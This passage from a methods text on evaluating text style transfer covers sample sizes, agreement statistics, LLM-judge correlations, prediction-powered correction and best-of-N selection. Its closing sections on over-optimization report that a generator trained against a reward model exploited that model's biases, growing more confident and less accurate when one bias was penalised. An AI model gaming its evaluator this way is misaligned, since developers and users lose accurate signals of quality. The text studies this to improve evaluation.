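The Italian headline study shows how much a small sample can establish. One of the three annotators correctly named the newspaper for 58% of 200 headlines. Someone who guesses would average 50%, with a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

So 58% is about 2.3 standard errors above chance (0.08 / 0.035). Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50% only about 2% of the time. With 100 headlines, 58% would be only 1.6 standard errors above chance, which most researchers would not count as evidence that the annotator could do the task.

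As a rule of thumb, a judge with true accuracy *a* needs about 2 / (*a* − 0.5)² texts for an 80% chance of a result that differs significantly from guessing at the usual 5% level.

| Judge's true accuracy | Texts needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 800 |
| 58% | 310 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 70% | 50 |

According to Briakou and colleagues, most style transfer papers had people judge about 100 outputs per system. That is enough to detect an obvious style but not a subtle one. An evaluation of that size could easily miss an ability like the headline annotators'.

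Having one judge label more texts gives a more precise estimate of how well that judge does, but it doesn't show how other people would do. Three annotators can't represent all newspaper readers, however many headlines they label. Clark and colleagues instead used 130 workers for each combination of model and type of text, and gave each worker only five passages. A researcher needs many readers to support a claim about readers in general, but only a few good ones to get the best possible labels for particular texts.

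Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. The three headline annotators were right 59% of the time on average. If three judges are each right with probability a and their errors are independent, their majority is right with probability:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

For a = 0.59, this is about 63%. It would take about 17 independent judges to match the better headline classifier.

However, the annotators' errors probably weren't independent, because their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, while equally accurate independent judges would have an alpha of about 0.03. They were responding to some of the same things, including things that misled them, so their majority was probably right less than 63% of the time. Adding more judges can't correct a mistake that most readers make. If nearly everyone associates gossip with *Il Giornale*, a panel of 100 will still assign *la Repubblica*'s gossip to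 the wrong paper.

Russell and colleagues' experts did so well as a group partly because they looked for different things. One noticed that LLMs often invented people named Emily or Sarah, another judged whether quotations sounded natural, and a third focused on how the article flowed. One expert missed almost all of o1-pro's articles, but the others outvoted them.

Judges also get tired. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. Their figures are inconsistent, since 1,054 people judging at least five texts each would have produced more than 5,000 judgments, not 2,318. But it is easy to keep sessions short and show each judge the texts in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same system.

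### Which agreement statistic to report

If two judges give the same label to 90% of the texts, their agreement may be excellent or no better than chance, depending on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two editors each label 5 of 100 articles as slop, but never the same article. They agree on the other 90. If they had each labeled 5% of articles at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

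Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that get the label. In this example, chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, and AC1 is 0.89.

Both statistics describe these editors correctly. The editors agree that most articles aren't slop, which AC1 reflects, but they don't agree at all on which ones are, which kappa reflects. If the purpose is to find slop, kappa is more relevant. Reporting only AC1, the higher number, could give the impression that the editors can identify slop. It is safest to publish the counts behind both statistics: how many texts both editors labeled as slop, how many only one did and how many neither did.

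The editors really did disagree about which articles were slop. Shaib and colleagues caution that their low kappas partly reflect how rarely the editors used the label, but the editors applied it to 36% of the articles on average, and AC1 was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21. The choice of statistic matters more for particular faults. For factual problems, AC1 was 0.75 and kappa was 0.18, so the editors mostly agreed about which texts had none.

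Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient when there are more than two judges or when some of them skip texts. It can also handle ratings on a scale, counting a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. Researchers should choose which statistic to use before seeing the results. Only 20% of the papers that Briakou and colleagues reviewed reported any measure of agreement.

An evaluation with low agreement can still show which system readers prefer on average, although one reader's choice is weak evidence about a particular pair. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, general readers' kappa for writing quality was only 0.08 when they compared human writers with prompted LLMs, but as a group they clearly preferred the LLMs. Suppose every reader independently chooses the LLM's excerpt 62% of the time. Kappa will be about zero, because its correction for chance removes the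 agreement that comes from the shared preference, but with hundreds of readers the 62% is a reliable result.

Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, since they may share a mistaken belief. When the texts have known sources, as the real headlines did, the researcher should report accuracy as well as agreement.

### Is a difference that readers don't notice a difference of style?

De Mattei and colleagues hold that the classifier detects real differences between two newspapers' headline styles that people miss. In their follow-up, they add that style transfer in general tends to involve differences too subtle for people to judge well. Some people would disagree and say that if readers can't tell the two newspapers' headlines apart, the newspapers don't have different headline styles, even if a classifier can tell them apart.

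The best argument for their view is that writers have many habits that nobody notices. Scholars work out who wrote a disputed text partly by counting words such as "of" and "which". Few readers could tell which of two novelists uses "of" more often, but it would be odd to leave the habit out of a description of their styles. De Mattei and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which Baroni and Bernardini asked ten people, including professional translators, to distinguish translated texts from originals. A simple classifier did better than seven of them. Translation had evidently changed the writing, even though most of these people couldn't reliably see it.

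Readers may also respond to features they often struggle to identify consciously, such as how deeply clauses are nested. When Shaib and colleagues tried to predict the editors' slop labels from countable features of the text, grammatical features like this one worked better than vocabulary. But the predictions were poor, with an AUROC of at most 0.68, so this is only a hint that grammar influenced the editors.

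The opposing argument is that writers choose a style for its effect on readers. An editor who wants headlines in the style of *Il Giornale* presumably wants subscribers to find them familiar, and they won't if only a classifier can recognise the style. Readers' judgment is also an important check on the classifier. If style is whatever allows a classifier to tell two newspapers apart, then a website's choice of quotation mark is style, and relying on a shortcut like this could never count as a mistake.

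The headline study doesn't settle the dispute, partly because the newspapers' styles were partially visible to the annotators. All three scored above 50%, and they agreed with each other more than their accuracy alone would explain. They also judged one headline at a time, whereas people get to know a newspaper by reading many. In the simple model of perception described earlier, someone who is right about 58% of single headlines could be right about 82% of the time when judging 20 headlines from the same paper together. Real readers might not combine their impressions that well, but a researcher could easily test this by asking annotators to judge headlines in groups.

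The annotators weren't the best judges either. De Mattei and colleagues tried to recruit headline writers from one of the newspapers, but the newspaper declined. Those writers might have recognised their own conventions immediately, as frequent LLM users recognise phrases that chatbots often use. The fact that these three annotators rarely noticed the conventions doesn't show that no reader would.

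If expert readers shown 20 headlines still did no better than guessing, how to interpret the classifier's scores would depend on which features it used. Suppose *Il Giornale* tends to put the verb later in the headline, and the classifier relies on that. Verb position is a choice about how to write, so it seems reasonable to call it style even if readers never notice it. A quirk of the newspaper's website would not count as style. If the researcher can't find out what the classifier used, the evidence supports only the claim that the generator's headlines share some detectable feature with the newspaper's.

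## Comparing scores with human ratings and combining the two

When people and a classifier have scored the same texts, a researcher can measure their agreement, usually with a correlation. The correlation is 1 if scores and ratings rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls as the other rises. But a classifier can rank ten systems in the same order as readers do and still score individual texts inaccurately, so the researcher has to measure agreement on whichever the scores will be used to evaluate, systems or individual texts.

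### Single texts and whole systems

Suppose several systems have each rewritten the same n sentences, and both people and a classifier have scored every rewrite. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for two kinds of agreement, where C is a correlation:

- text level: (1/n) Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)
- system level: C(X̄, Ȳ)

Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the classifier's scores and people's ratings for all the rewrites of sentence i. X̄ and Ȳ are the systems' average scores and average ratings over all the sentences. Some studies instead calculate text-level agreement over the outputs of one system or over all the texts pooled.

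Automatic scores often agree with human ratings much more closely for whole systems than for single outputs. In *CUS-QA* (2025), an LLM judge's scores for answers correlated with human judgments at above 0.95 at the system level in most conditions. For single answers, the correlations of LLM-based measures were around 0.6 to 0.8. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang found a wider gap for ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Its ranking of question-answering systems was similar to people's, but its correlation with people's judgments of one system's answers was only 0.31. More than half of the distinct answers in their data were correct but scored below 0.5, for example because they worded a definition differently from the reference.

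Averaging explains most of the gap between text-level and system-level correlations. Suppose readers' ratings of one system's texts have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's score is the rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The text-level correlation is then 1 / √(1 + 9), or about 0.32. Averaging over 1,000 texts per system reduces the error's standard deviation to 3 / √1,000, or about 0.09. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the system-level correlation is about 0.95.

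Only random errors cancel in this way. Suppose a classifier's scores match readers' ratings exactly, except that it adds half a point to every text with curly quotation marks. If all of system A's texts have curly marks and none of system B's do, the classifier will rank A above B even when readers rate B 0.3 points higher. Within each system, its scores will still match the ratings apart from a constant. System-level agreement can therefore also be worse than agreement on each system's texts, and scoring more texts won't help.

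A system-level correlation is also weak evidence when it covers only a few systems. With four systems, a random ranking matches the readers' ranking one time in 24. How much the systems differ also matters. According to the review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), earlier work found that automatic measures do not reliably quantify improvements between systems, which developers usually want to know.

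An LLM judge's average score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed for 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

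Most of these changes were on close calls. The outcome changed 43.4% of the time when a separate run had shown no preference between the answers, compared with about 5% when it had shown a strong preference. Asking the judge for a verdict without any reasoning reduced the changes to 5.6% of outcomes, but it also raised ties from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. The greater consistency therefore doesn't show that the verdicts were any closer to readers' opinions.

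A claim that one system is better than another requires system-level agreement. A researcher who uses the scores to discard bad texts, choose among drafts or label training data needs text-level agreement. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a case in which the system rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the measure.

### How well style transfer measures agree with people

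In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared many automatic measures with human ratings. Their systems changed the sentiment of sentences in English, Hindi and Bengali, and removed toxic language in English and Hindi. The table gives correlations between automatic measures and human ratings of how well the systems changed the style.

| Measure | Sentiment, three languages | Toxicity, two languages |
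|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier's label | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Trained classifier's confidence | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| GPT-4, rating on a scale | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.77 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating on a scale | −0.17 to 0.16 | 0.20 |

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the classifier's agreement as moderate to good. That seems fair for sentiment but generous for toxicity, where the labels account for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings. GPT-4 did much better than the classifier even when it could answer only yes or no. Most of the gap is therefore not due to labels being too coarse to show that one rewrite is slightly more polite than another. The Llama results show that one LLM judge can be unreliable even when another does well.

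The usual measures of content and fluency did worse. BLEU's correlation with ratings of content preservation was between 0.14 and 0.45, and the correlation between GPT-2 perplexity and fluency ratings was never above 0.17. An overall score that combined the best existing measure of each criterion had a correlation of between −0.04 and 0.32 with people's overall ratings.

Scores can also agree well with human ratings because of the choice of test texts. *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) showed this for measures of content preservation. These measures usually compare a rewrite with its source, so they can't distinguish a change of style from a change of content. Their scores had still matched human ratings reasonably well in earlier tests.

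The researchers suspected that in existing data, the successful rewrites happened to stay close to their sources, so they built a set of 500 rewrites without this pattern. Each source sentence had one rewrite that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that kept more of the wording but contained an error. For a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch, the second rewrite replaced Brazil's president with its first lady.

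| Measure | Correlation on ordinary system outputs | Correlation on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, was the best measure on ordinary outputs but nearly useless on the new set. The low figures show that the earlier agreement depended on a coincidence in the data. They don't predict how these measures will do on ordinary text, because Pauli and colleagues deliberately built the new set so that similarity and accuracy would conflict. A researcher could test a style classifier in the same way, using some rewrites that have only the suspected cue and some that have only the style.

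In four of the datasets that Pauli and colleagues examined, human ratings of style and fluency correlated at 0.67 to 0.83. On data like this, a measure that perfectly captured fluency and ignored style would agree with the style ratings better than Mukherjee and colleagues' classifier did on their own data. Comparing an evaluator's scores with style ratings only among texts that readers found equally fluent would show whether it measures style separately from fluency.

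Combining several measures may make up for the weaknesses of each. Jangra and colleagues tested a weighted vote among BLEU, ROUGE-1 (another overlap measure), a model trained to represent style, and GPT-4.1. The vote chose the text closer to an author's style 82.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4.1, the best single evaluator. They conclude that combinations work better than any one evaluator, but the difference is only about ten answers in 1,908. When the votes had equal weight, the best combination only tied with GPT-4.1 overall. GPT-4.1 alone was also slightly better at telling apart two authors who wrote the same type of text.

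The benefit was clearer among the measures that didn't use an LLM. A weighted vote of four of them was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for BLEU, the best single measure. Different kinds of measure can correct each other's errors, as human judges can. ROUGE-1 and the style model were equally accurate overall but disagreed on 35% of the comparisons between authors. Three weaker measures have fewer errors to correct when they are added to one strong judge.

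### Correcting a classifier with a small human sample

Instead of choosing between human labels and classifier scores, a researcher can combine them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the trade-off: a small set of human labels gives an imprecise estimate, while a large set of judge scores gives a biased one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a widely used way to get some of the benefits of both. It takes the classifier's average over all the texts and corrects it by the average difference between people and the classifier on a labeled sample:

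estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yⱼ − f(xⱼ)]

Here f is the classifier's score, y is the human label, N is the number of texts that only the classifier has scored, and n is the number that people have labeled too. If the two sets are separate random samples from the same source, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

As *PERRY* (2025) explains, the first part of the estimate is precise because it uses many texts, and the second part removes the bias even if the classifier is poor.

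Suppose a classifier has scored 10,000 rewrites and labels 72% of them as having the target style. Readers label another 300 and accept 58%. For 19% of those 300, the classifier accepts the text and the readers reject it, and for 6% the reverse is true. The classifier therefore overestimates the share of texts in the target style by 13 percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59.

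The standard error is the square root of the variance. The differences between readers and classifier have a variance of 0.25 − 0.13² = 0.2331, so the standard error is:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 10,000 + 0.2331 / 300) = 0.0282

The 300 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 300) = 0.0285, so the 10,000 classifier scores added almost no precision. The classifier's own estimate of 72% would have looked far more precise, with a standard error of 0.0045, but it was off by about 13 points.

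A better classifier helps much more. If it disagrees with readers on only 10% of texts, wrongly accepting 8% and wrongly rejecting 2%, the standard error falls to 0.0186. Without the classifier, that precision would take about 710 human labels.

The first classifier helps little because its differences from the readers vary almost as much as the readers' labels do. If those differences varied more, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the labels alone. To avoid this, the researcher can multiply the classifier's scores by a weight in both parts of the formula, using a smaller weight when the classifier is less informative. The best weights here are about 0.5 for the first classifier and 0.8 for the second.

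| Method | Standard error, 25% disagreement | Standard error, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | 0.0285 | 0.0285 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.0282 | 0.0186 |
| The same with the best weight | 0.0251 | 0.0176 |

Chaganty and colleagues had used a weighted correction of this kind in 2018, and proved that no other unbiased method using the same information has a lower worst-case variance. It reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% in their tests. One reason was the weak measures of the time, such as ROUGE. Another was that people disagreed with each other, which a better classifier can't fix. If the aim is to estimate what the average reader thinks, the method reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of:

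(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the classifier's scores and the average reader's ratings, and γ is the variation between readers of the same text divided by the variation between texts. With ρ = 0.7 and perfectly consistent readers (γ = 0), the method roughly halves the number of labels needed. For the overall quality of summaries, Chaganty and colleagues found a γ of 1.0. At that level, the same classifier reduces the number of labels by a factor of only 1.3, and even a perfect classifier would reduce it by a factor of 2. A clearer task can therefore help as much as a better classifier. When they asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, the variation between people fell to about a third.

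Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. The savings they found in practice were smaller still. The limit applies when a researcher uses an existing LLM to judge a newer one that may be better. It does not cover the example with 10% disagreement, which saves more than half, because the classifier there labels 90% of the texts correctly, while the generator succeeds on only 58%.

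*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends, as a rule of thumb, a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and human ratings. At that level, each human label is about as informative as one and a half labels without the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues' trained classifier would miss this threshold in all five of their tests, with squared correlations of 0.13 to 0.37, while GPT-4 would meet it in all five.

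Another method uses the human-labeled texts to estimate how often the classifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a text, then uses those error rates to correct the share of all texts that it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this method is also more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of the error rates and the true share of acceptable texts.

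Both methods correct an average, not the individual labels, so a researcher still won't know which of the 10,000 rewrites the classifier got wrong. The labeled texts must also be a random sample of the output being evaluated. If the classifier scores one system's texts higher because of their punctuation, a correction based on another system's texts won't remove that bias, so each system needs its own labels. Finally, the correction depends on the accuracy of the human labels. For the Italian headlines, where people could barely identify the newspaper, it would pull the estimate towards the annotators' mistakes.

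### Choosing the highest-scoring text

Developers often have an LLM write several answers to a prompt and keep the one that an evaluator scores highest (best-of-N selection). An evaluator's overall correlation with human ratings can greatly overstate how well it picks the best answer to a particular prompt.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Many developers would accept this, but the judge picked the best answer only 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieved:

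recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

The judge's recovery was 21%. The overall correlation was misleading because 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. The judge's scores often showed which prompts had produced better answers in general, but this doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt. Once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27.

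The same could happen with a style classifier. Readers and the classifier might both score rewritten love letters higher for Shakespearean style than rewritten parking notices. This would raise the overall correlation, even if the classifier couldn't identify which of four parking notices was the most Shakespearean.

Landesberg found the same pattern with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
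|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge. In a simple model where scores and quality both follow a bell curve within each prompt, expected recovery equals this correlation. Five judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the model gives a reasonable first guess at how useful a judge will be for selection.

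Ties explain some of GPT-5's poor result. It used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When it compared two answers directly instead, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Including obviously bad answers in a test can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. A researcher who plans to use a judge to select among similar drafts should therefore test it on similar drafts.

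### Over-optimization

In the simple model, selecting from more candidates always helps a little. Real evaluators can fail more badly, because a search for high scores also finds their mistakes. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains an odd feature that readers hate but that gets the evaluator's highest score. A random sample of 300 texts for checking the evaluator has a 74% chance of containing no such text, so the evaluator's agreement with readers will probably look excellent. With best-of-4 selection, the feature will rarely appear among the candidates. But if a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 texts, there is a 63% chance that the chosen text has the feature.

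Training is riskier than selection because the generator can learn to produce such a feature every time. The result is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure stops improving or falls. The problem is older than LLMs. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 finding that developers had tuned summarization systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human summaries, although human judges saw hardly any improvement.

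Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when a bias is removed from the evaluator, the generator can start exploiting a different one. They trained a small Llama model to score well on a reward model, but subtracted points for length. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalties, one of which was zero. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

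| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

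Lamparth and colleagues explain that admitting uncertainty takes extra words and that reward models already tend to favor confident answers, so a length penalty further discourages hedging. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the fall in accuracy, and pressure to be brief may have harmed accuracy in other ways. The experiment also covers only one small model and one reward model.

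They also prove, more generally, that no test on a fixed collection of texts can show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it or went too far, even if the researcher knows the true quality of every text. The proof uses four cases with the same evaluator, correction and test texts but different starting LLMs. Every test on those texts gives the same result in all four cases, but training leads to a different outcome in each. The outcome depends on what the generator learns to write, and the fixed collection may contain nothing like it.

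One published correction for length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a collection of answers. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models now favored shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. They also surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Some of the corrections may still have worked, and 12 of the papers reported better results after training or selection.

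### Evaluating a system after optimization

A developer who uses one evaluator to train a generator or select its text should report results from another. If training raises the generator's success rate from 72% to 95% on the first evaluator but only from 70% to 71% on the second, the generator has probably learned something specific to the first. If both rates rise substantially, the improvement may be real, but the evaluators could also share a shortcut, such as relying on a website's quotation marks. The second evaluator should therefore have different training data and, if possible, a different base model. It stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose the best of 50 versions, so it is best saved for the final test.

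The developer also needs new human labels for the optimized text, because the earlier ones show the classifier's errors on text that the system no longer writes. In the earlier example, the classifier overestimated the share of text in the target style by 13 percentage points. If it labels 95% of the trained system's output as having that style, the old correction gives an estimate of 82%. But the system may have improved its score mainly by exaggerating cues that readers don't care about, and readers might accept only 60%. Even 100 new labels would reveal a gap that large, since the standard error of the new estimate would be about 5 points.

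For best-of-N selection, people should label several candidates for the same prompt, including close competitors, so that the developer can calculate recovery. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers who correct a known bias then test on text that the generator produces under the corrected evaluator, starting from at least two different LLMs. They suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. The test can rule out a shift in the bias only to the features measured.
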